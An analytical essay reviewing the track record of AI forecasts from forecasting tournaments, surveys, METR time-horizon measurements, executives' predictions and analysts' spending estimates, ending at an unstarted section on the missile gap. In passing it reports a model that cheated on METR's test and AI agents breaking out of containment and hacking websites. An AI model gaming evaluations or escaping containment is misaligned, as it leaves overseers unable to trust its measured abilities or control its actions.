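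The experts were more optimistic than the other group about both technologies, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from specialists' tendency to expect progress, and not only from knowing more about language models.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Those methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

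### A survey of people who expected a lot

In another test, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly early in their careers and unusually impressed by AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

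| | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
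| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was somewhat too high, and the other two were too low by 13 and 20 percentage points. Some forecasters who underestimated the Cybench score thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

But while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two-thirds of the ranked participants made their forecasts after the announcement, so they could take this result into account.

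The revenue forecast was far worse, even though the participants expected more from AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a four-month-old OpenAI figure. The companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If participants had applied the growth they expected to that figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, so the old number explains at most 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year.

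Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Many participants had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. They were also predicting how a company would rate its own models, which is a different skill from predicting what the models can do.

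AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, productivity and public opinion. Nobody can score the full set of forecasts until the year ends.

### Early results for 2026

Some other forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In its April and May survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

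METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably METR's usual headline measure, the length of tasks that models complete half the time (the 50% horizon). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* shows that for models released between November 2025 and April 2026, the horizon for completing tasks 80% of the time was roughly four to ten times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Even 4 hours is above all three of the panel's medians, and 10 hours would exceed the eight hours that the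 median expert expected in 2030.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, has also struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March she had abandoned her forecast as much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A working week is near the top of her January range and well short of her March guess, so she may have overcorrected.

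None of these figures is precise. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to more than 60, because only five of the 228 tasks in its old test took people 16 hours or more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the test, METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

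*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing at a constant rate may therefore be assuming more progress in some years than in others.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress on this measure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by the summer of 2025. That August, Greenblatt acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this hadn't happened. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in that scenario.

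### The Riemann hypothesis

A much bigger surprise was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, among others, when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to a summary by Bazir.

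The squared error is 0.16 for the 2040 forecast and 0.64 for the 2030 one. Nobody had asked the panel about 2026. Spreading the 20% evenly over the months to the end of 2030 gives about a 5% chance of a solution within the first 14 months, which is when the proof came. The panel would probably have given a lower figure, since most people expected AI to be better at mathematics in 2030 than in 2026.

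The quarter of experts who gave a probability of at least 81% by 2040 look most accurate in hindsight, with a squared error of 0.04 or less. But someone who confidently predicts every breakthrough will also score well on a question about one that happened.

The same proof might not count under a differently worded question. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median date among 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, so the forecasters could have foreseen the proof and still chosen a later date.

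### Programmers who thought AI was saving them time

The best evidence of people expecting too much from AI comes from an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. On those tasks, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

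The programmers expected that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Outside experts, who had read a detailed description of the study, expected a larger reduction. The 34 specialists in economics predicted 61 minutes, and the 54 in machine learning predicted 62. Such a task actually took 119 minutes with AI. After the study, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

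Tasks they expected to take a long time usually did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and dozens of hours of using it hardly changed their minds.

Becker and colleagues found several likely causes. The programmers knew their projects very well, so they needed less help, and the AI did poorly on the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers caution that AI might well save time on a small new project or on unfamiliar code.

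The slowdown is also uncertain, because with only 16 programmers, plausible values ranged from 2% to 39% more time. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the savings that everyone had predicted. This is why METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much better supported summary than "AI slows down developers".

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many didn't want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more).

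The real savings were probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who relied on AI most. METR concluded that AI was likely saving programmers more time than in early 2025, but that the experiment gave only weak evidence of how much.

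Surveys give higher estimates. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR (2026) explains that people can be drawn to tasks that AI makes quick but that aren't very important, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment.

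Estimates for the AI companies are no easier to check. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming that each line was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate relies heavily on evidence that outsiders can't see, and Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

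### Being right about tests and wrong about the world

An accurate forecast of how AI will perform on a test may still mislead people about how useful AI will be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are tidier than most real jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. A two-hour task in METR's test is one that would take a new hire two hours, but someone who already knows the project may need much less time.

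*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The original *AI 2027* forecasts were more than 110 times as long. Much of this gap reflects the difference between tests and real work, so it doesn't prove that forecasts of test results were inaccurate. But the gap is a serious problem for people who use test results to predict when AI will replace researchers.

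Other recent results agree with Naam's. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

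Adoption can also outpace measured usefulness. In 2025, AI companies' revenue grew to nearly twice what enthusiasts had predicted, while programmers in METR's study lost time by using AI. Most of those programmers kept using Cursor, and some said that AI made the work less tiring. People will pay for less tiring work, or for a tool they wrongly believe saves them time. The programmers were also a special case, and many other customers may have saved time.

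Politics has been harder to predict than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but its political and cultural ones mostly failed, such as an internet divided into separate ideological systems. Similarly, *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete.

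Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict AI's abilities by extending a straight line on a graph, but there is no such line for how voters or governments will react. This is plausible, though readers who already know what happened can easily judge a vague technical prediction too generously. Some political forecasts may also have been early rather than simply wrong. The AI Digest participants expected too much public concern by December 2025, but by September 2026 protests against data centres had spread across the United States.

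### Does a good record make a long-range forecast more credible?

The tournament gives little reason to think that the people who were right about 2025 can tell others what to expect in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

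This result rules out a strong connection with accuracy but leaves room for a modest one. A study of 169 people can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.15 from zero. Scores based on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck, which makes any real connection look weaker. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

The AI Digest survey had a similar result for timelines. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The group's record therefore supports later dates as much as 2030, its median date, although the AI Futures Project remarks that the group's good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level machines are on course to arrive that year.

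People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI considers that disagreement a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Better benchmark forecasts won't settle it. Forecasters' track records on questions about real work and revenue would be more relevant, but few exist so far.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, because they considered it nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have been only slightly closer, having given that outcome a 99% chance compared with the experts' 91%, and the result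 will be almost no help in deciding which group to believe about the years after 2030.

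## Are executives, investors and officials overconfident about AI, or underconfident?

Unlike tournament forecasters, executives, investors and officials rarely write down probabilities or agree in advance how to score them, even though far more depends on their expectations.

Many of their forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the IMF. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets. Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, complains that such outlooks give no odds or deadlines. For example, if a bank writes that "AI is a risk", nothing that happens in the following year can refute it.

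### What would a fair test look like?

Forecasters have to commit to a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise people can change the standard afterwards, often without noticing. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other sceptical computer scientists would have seen grounds for panic in AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and in AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. He scorns people who now say that nobody ever doubted it, and who then name some further achievement that would really change their minds.

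The list of predictions also has to include the ones that came true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took until 1997. The archive sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", so it leaves out correct predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does include them. By September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and one had come true. This doesn't show that executives are right 20% of the time, because the ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be extreme.

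People can also become famous for a single correct prediction. Mouynes gives the example of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who predicted the war between the United States and Iran. Jiang has made hundreds of other predictions, most of them unresolved or wrong.

The deadlines of predictions can also bias the score. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2043 can be proved right before then but not wrong, and the reverse is true of a prediction that it won't. So a tally made today will include the optimists' short-range claims, many of them wrong, and the sceptics' worst mistakes, but it will leave out most of the sceptics' possible successes, which are still years away.

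### Eleven predictions by leaders and critics

The predictions below come from optimists and sceptics. One of the most sceptical comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The predictions are all fairly well known, so the number that were right or wrong can't be used to estimate how reliable leaders are in general.

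| Who and when | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so stop training them | Wrong, judged by jobs |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance that AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | A 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 | Open |
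| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI will take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Graded wrong, but debatable |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Late |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Models will match Nobel laureates across many fields in two to four years (70–80% confident) | Open until March 2029 |
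| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI will exist by early 2027 | Open, with a few months left |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | AI will soon solve major open problems in mathematics | Right |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic, on Schmidt's forecast | "Pure fantasy" | Wrong |

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger judged this prediction by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Employment is a slightly unfair test of a claim about who reads scans better, but Hinton also advised people to stop training radiologists, and the United States now has a radiologist shortage.

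The ledger's one success is Yudkowsky's, in a bet with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning olympiad gold at least a 16% chance, compared with Christiano's 8%. He was right that Christiano's figure was too low, but recording the result as a "hit" leaves out that Yudkowsky didn't expect it either. At 16%, his Brier score was 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50%.

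Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on what counts as joining a workforce. Agents didn't do so in 2025 by the ledger's standard. But Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, said in January 2026 that he had not written any code by hand for more than two months, according to Fortune (2026). So agents were doing a good deal of the work at some firms before the end of 2025.

Amodei's claim about code has been examined most closely. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. Seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated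 that AI wrote roughly 50% of the lines that staff merged into shared code. Counting every throwaway script would have brought the share closer to 90%.

In January, Cherny put the share at "pretty much 100%" across the company. If he was right, the prediction came true at Anthropic within about ten months, near the early end of the 9 to 15 months that Redwood's critic had expected. But his figure may be wrong, because the same critic had already found another Anthropic employee's figure of 90% to be false. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year. Its writer, John Gruber, had saved it expecting to laugh, but decided that although Amodei "wasn't exactly right", his main mistake was putting the point too glibly.

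Even a correct figure would have been weaker evidence of higher productivity than it seemed. Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

Amodei's bigger prediction will soon be tested. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that models would be able to do any remote work that people do, including tasks lasting days, weeks or months. AI has since proved major results in mathematics. But the longest tasks in METR's November results take a person about a working week, and models presumably complete those only half the time. Unless progress is very fast this winter, Anthropic's official expectation of powerful AI by early 2027 will be wrong about long tasks, though Amodei's looser version allows two more years. Redwood's critic worries that the company will be slow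 to admit it if the forecast is wrong.

Schmidt's forecast looked as rash as any of these when he made it. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

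Todd suggests that when company leaders promise something in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months. This rule fits Amodei's prediction about code. But Todd derived it in hindsight from 18 months of unusually fast progress, and it would have been useless for judging Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

Amodei judges his own record more favourably. He told Patel in February that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin would be excellent for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is several times as long as the whole period covered by a forecast of three to six months.

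### Analysts kept expecting the spending to slow down

Investors' expectations are better documented, because bank analysts publish forecasts of each company's spending and revise them every few months. Goldman Sachs found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' consensus forecasts implied that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would grow by roughly 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% in both years.

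The error continued in 2026. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that the consensus forecast for that year's capital spending rose by $127 billion to $667 billion once companies began to announce their fourth-quarter results and plans, so analysts had previously expected about $540 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now puts the 2026 total at $777 billion. We can use these figures to compare expected and actual growth for three years, though the lists of companies may differ slightly.

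| Year | Growth expected at the start | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | 56% |
| 2025 | about 20% | 73% |
| 2026 | about 31% | 87% (latest estimate) |

Errors in a growth rate add up quickly. Two years of 20% growth would have taken spending from $154 billion in 2023 to $222 billion in 2025, but it reached $416 billion.

Forecasts for individual companies moved even more. According to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*, analysts' estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending has climbed from $82 billion to $301 billion. The five largest spenders have all had their biggest upward revisions in at least a decade.

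These forecasts seem to be biased downwards. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should guess too low about as often as too high, and anyone who can predict that they will raise their forecast next year should raise it now. Three misses in the same direction are some evidence of bias, but they all come from one boom, so they are closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

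Analysts may be underestimating spending again. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's figures is that spending will rise by about 42% to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly flat until 2030. Goldman Sachs already calls the 2027 figure "likely too conservative". But spending will presumably level off in some year, and an analyst who has learned to add 30% to every estimate will then badly overestimate it.

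The companies' own spending plans were also too low, but by less. Between January and October, the four largest raised their combined plans for 2026 by up to $100 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Executives have a reason to announce a modest budget at first, because shareholders who dislike the spending are easier to win over gradually. So we can't tell how much of the increase they expected.

Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly aggressive, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the frontier companies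 was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may prove too high.

AI shares could still be overpriced. Analysts can underestimate how much companies will spend while investors overestimate what that spending will earn, and the more companies spend, the more investors stand to lose from that mistake. Banks' forecasts of share prices aren't consistently too high or too low. Mouynes notes that their targets for the S&P 500 were too high for 2022, when the index fell 19%, and too low for 2023, when it rose 24%.

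### Officials rarely say anything that can be scored

Officials' best-known statements about AI are hard to score for accuracy. Ursula von der Leyen forecast that AI would approach human reasoning within a year, but she didn't specify a clear outcome. David Sacks said the "Doomer narratives were wrong" but added that things could change, which left his claim with neither a date nor a clear outcome. The British white paper of March 2023 called existential risk low-probability but gave no figure.

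Budget offices and central banks have to put a number on future productivity growth to project tax revenue or set interest rates. Even a small change in that number matters a great deal, because it changes the estimate of how much debt future taxes can repay.

But two or three years of data can hardly test these assumptions. An office that assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth should expect output per hour after two years to be 0.2% higher than it would be without AI. An office that assumes 0.5 points should expect it to be 1% higher. Productivity growth can easily differ by a full percentage point from one year to the next because of recessions, revisions to the data or changes in who is working, so the same statistics could be consistent with both assumptions.

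Executives, investors and officials who were cautious about AI have little to regret so far. Todd, who thinks nearly everybody underestimated the technology, agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment yet, and he didn't expect one by now. An official who had planned for an economic upheaval by 2026 would have been wrong. But the lack of an upheaval so far isn't enough to rule one out by 2030, because most forecasters who expect one expect it after 2026.

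Officials could be too sure of their estimates without consistently overestimating or underestimating AI. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment on aid programmes, people became too sure of their estimates after seeing new evidence. A finance ministry that uses a single growth figure in its projections does something similar, even if its staff privately think a wide range of figures is possible.

### Who changed their minds in late 2026?

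The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the sharpest public reversals on how soon advanced AI will arrive. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

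AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, mostly through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open new areas of mathematics. Patel agrees, but thinks this strengthens his case because AI got so far without that ability. Mathematicians want understanding, but an AI company mostly wants to know which training method produces a better model, so persistence may be more useful there.

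He also relies on the companies' internal figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and a researcher who spends seven times as much on it may not make seven times as many discoveries.

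Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalls spending a year and a half arguing that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job as people do. He still thinks that is a real weakness, but he no longer expects it to prevent AI from automating AI research.

Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, though a shorter one than before. A 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. If the title fairly summarized his view, his forecast moved about 15 years earlier in less than two years.

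In a debate hosted by Patel, Erdil said that he and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks there is still too little evidence for such a powerful feedback loop. He also made checkable predictions for 2027: AI that beats any video game sold on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

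Almost all recent changes in forecasts have been towards earlier dates. By the argument about analysts above, this suggests that many people had been reacting too slowly to the evidence. It isn't proof, because the mathematical results were a large surprise that everyone saw at the same time, and a careful forecaster should change their forecast a lot after a surprise like that.

### What pushes the errors one way or the other?

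The incentive to promote their companies is the most obvious cause of executives' miscalibration, and it usually makes their forecasts of AI capability too high. A critic at Redwood points out that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. AI companies also have an incentive to be modest in budget announcements and prospectuses, so self-interest can push one executive's forecasts in opposite directions.

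Honest people can produce a biased average too. If AGI is really ten years away and people's estimates are spread evenly from 2 to 18 years, but only those who expect it within eight years go to work for an AI company, the average estimate inside the company will be five years. Campaign groups that want to stop AI probably select their staff in much the same way. This selection is far from perfect, since Sanders was working at OpenAI when he put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, and Erdil is now at Google DeepMind.

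Caution pushes banks and government offices toward underestimating AI instead. An analyst who predicts 20% growth along with everybody else will keep their job if growth turns out to be 50%, but one who alone predicts 80% and is wrong may not. Mouynes adds that boards often use outlooks to justify decisions they have already made, in which case nobody involved has much reason to want a surprising forecast.

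People also find it hard to judge exponential growth. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling will go to 8%, then 16%, then 32%, but people can easily expect 6% next. Todd admits that he made this mistake. He predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Extrapolating a trend can also lead to error. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was "confident" that exponential growth in computing would give machines humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computers did keep getting faster, but the added speed did not give them those abilities by then.

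The fear of looking foolish pushes people towards whatever their colleagues already believe. In March 2025 that meant caution, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". By the autumn of 2026, sceptics had begun to risk looking foolish. A September interview, Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), quoted Brown, an AI researcher, in its headline: "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI." A person could meet that aim by always overestimating AI.

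### A lean in one direction, or too much certainty?

Whether AI forecasts are too high or too low depends on the forecaster and the subject. Executives have tended to predict new abilities too early, often by months rather than decades, while analysts have underestimated spending. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. A minister therefore can't correct an adviser's forecasts by adding or subtracting a few years. Someone who discounted Amodei's forecasts as hype would have been a little more accurate about code in 2025, but much less accurate about Anthropic's revenue, which exceeded even his own plans.

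Overprecision is the more widespread fault, though the evidence for it is thinner because leaders rarely give ranges. When they do, the ranges are often narrow. Amodei gave a range of three to six months, and the outcome fell outside it. Hinton expressed no uncertainty about his forecast.

Sceptics can be overprecise too. The best example is the figure of 0.4%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show how they calculated it. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043, including inventing the algorithms (60%), getting the running cost below $25 an hour (16%) and avoiding a derailment by war (70%), and multiply the probabilities. They knew that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number, but they argue that their method is fair because they estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

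But their answer is very sensitive to small changes in the ten probabilities. Multiplying them gives the same result as ten steps of about 58% each. At 70% each, the total would be about 3%, and at 80% it would be 11%, or 27 times their figure. They consider anything above 10% unreasonable, but the judges of the contest they had entered held views ranging from about 10% to 45%. The precaution described earlier, which is worth taking above a 5% chance, would become worthwhile at about 74% per step. Few people can tell a 58% chance from a 74% chance when guessing about the next twenty years of chip design, regulation and war.

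## Can a forecast bring about, or prevent, the future it describes?

A forecast about AI can affect its own outcome by influencing how much people spend on AI, who goes to work on it and which precautions governments take. This effect is called *reflexivity*. Scoring a forecast normally assumes that the forecast did not affect the result, as is the case with weather forecasts.

Suppose a certain level of AI would take $1 trillion of research and chips to build. If investors expect it in 20 years and spend $50 billion a year, it arrives in 20 years. If they expect it in five years and spend $200 billion a year, it arrives in five. Either forecast comes true if investors believe it. But if that level of AI takes $4 trillion, investors who believe the five-year forecast and spend $200 billion a year will wait 20 years. The forecast is then wrong by 15 years, but it still shortens the wait, which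 would have been 80 years at $50 billion a year.

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If experts see a 30% chance of a disaster, and precautions then cut it to 3%, the disaster will probably not happen and the experts will look like alarmists. Anthropic's warning about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview will be hard to judge for this reason. When a company fixes a flaw before attackers find it, nobody can tell whether an attack would have followed.

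### How strong is the effect?

The sociologist Robert Merton described how a forecast can bring about the future it predicts in his essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which gave the process its name. In his best-known example, depositors wrongly believe that a bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. He called a forecast that prevents the future it predicts a "suicidal prophecy". In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different outcome and at least some of the people involved mistakenly think that their belief only reflected the facts.

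Moore's law meets the first condition better than the second. It began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and chip companies later used it as a planning target. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to that pace. Since the companies understood this, the law was closer, by Biggs's definition, to a convention such as driving on the left. Sarma and colleagues think that such shared forecasts can be useful, and that shared AI timelines could help people coordinate safety research.

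New technologies usually begin with vague promises. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that people turn these promises into requirements. For example, a researcher says that a machine might one day translate speech, a funder pays for the work, and the project then has to deliver it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), summarising work by Mads Borup and his colleagues, explains that promises also attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make success more likely. But Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe "hype-disappointment cycles", in which expectations suddenly stop motivating people.

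*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of AI risk for usually omitting such effects. The effects are plausible, but where researchers have measured self-fulfilling beliefs, they have often found modest effects. Biggs reviews experiments in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were especially promising. Even under the best conditions, only 63% of those pupils later scored above the median of the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Biggs also found little evidence that bank runs in the United States had often destroyed solvent banks.

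### The missile gap, 1957–1961

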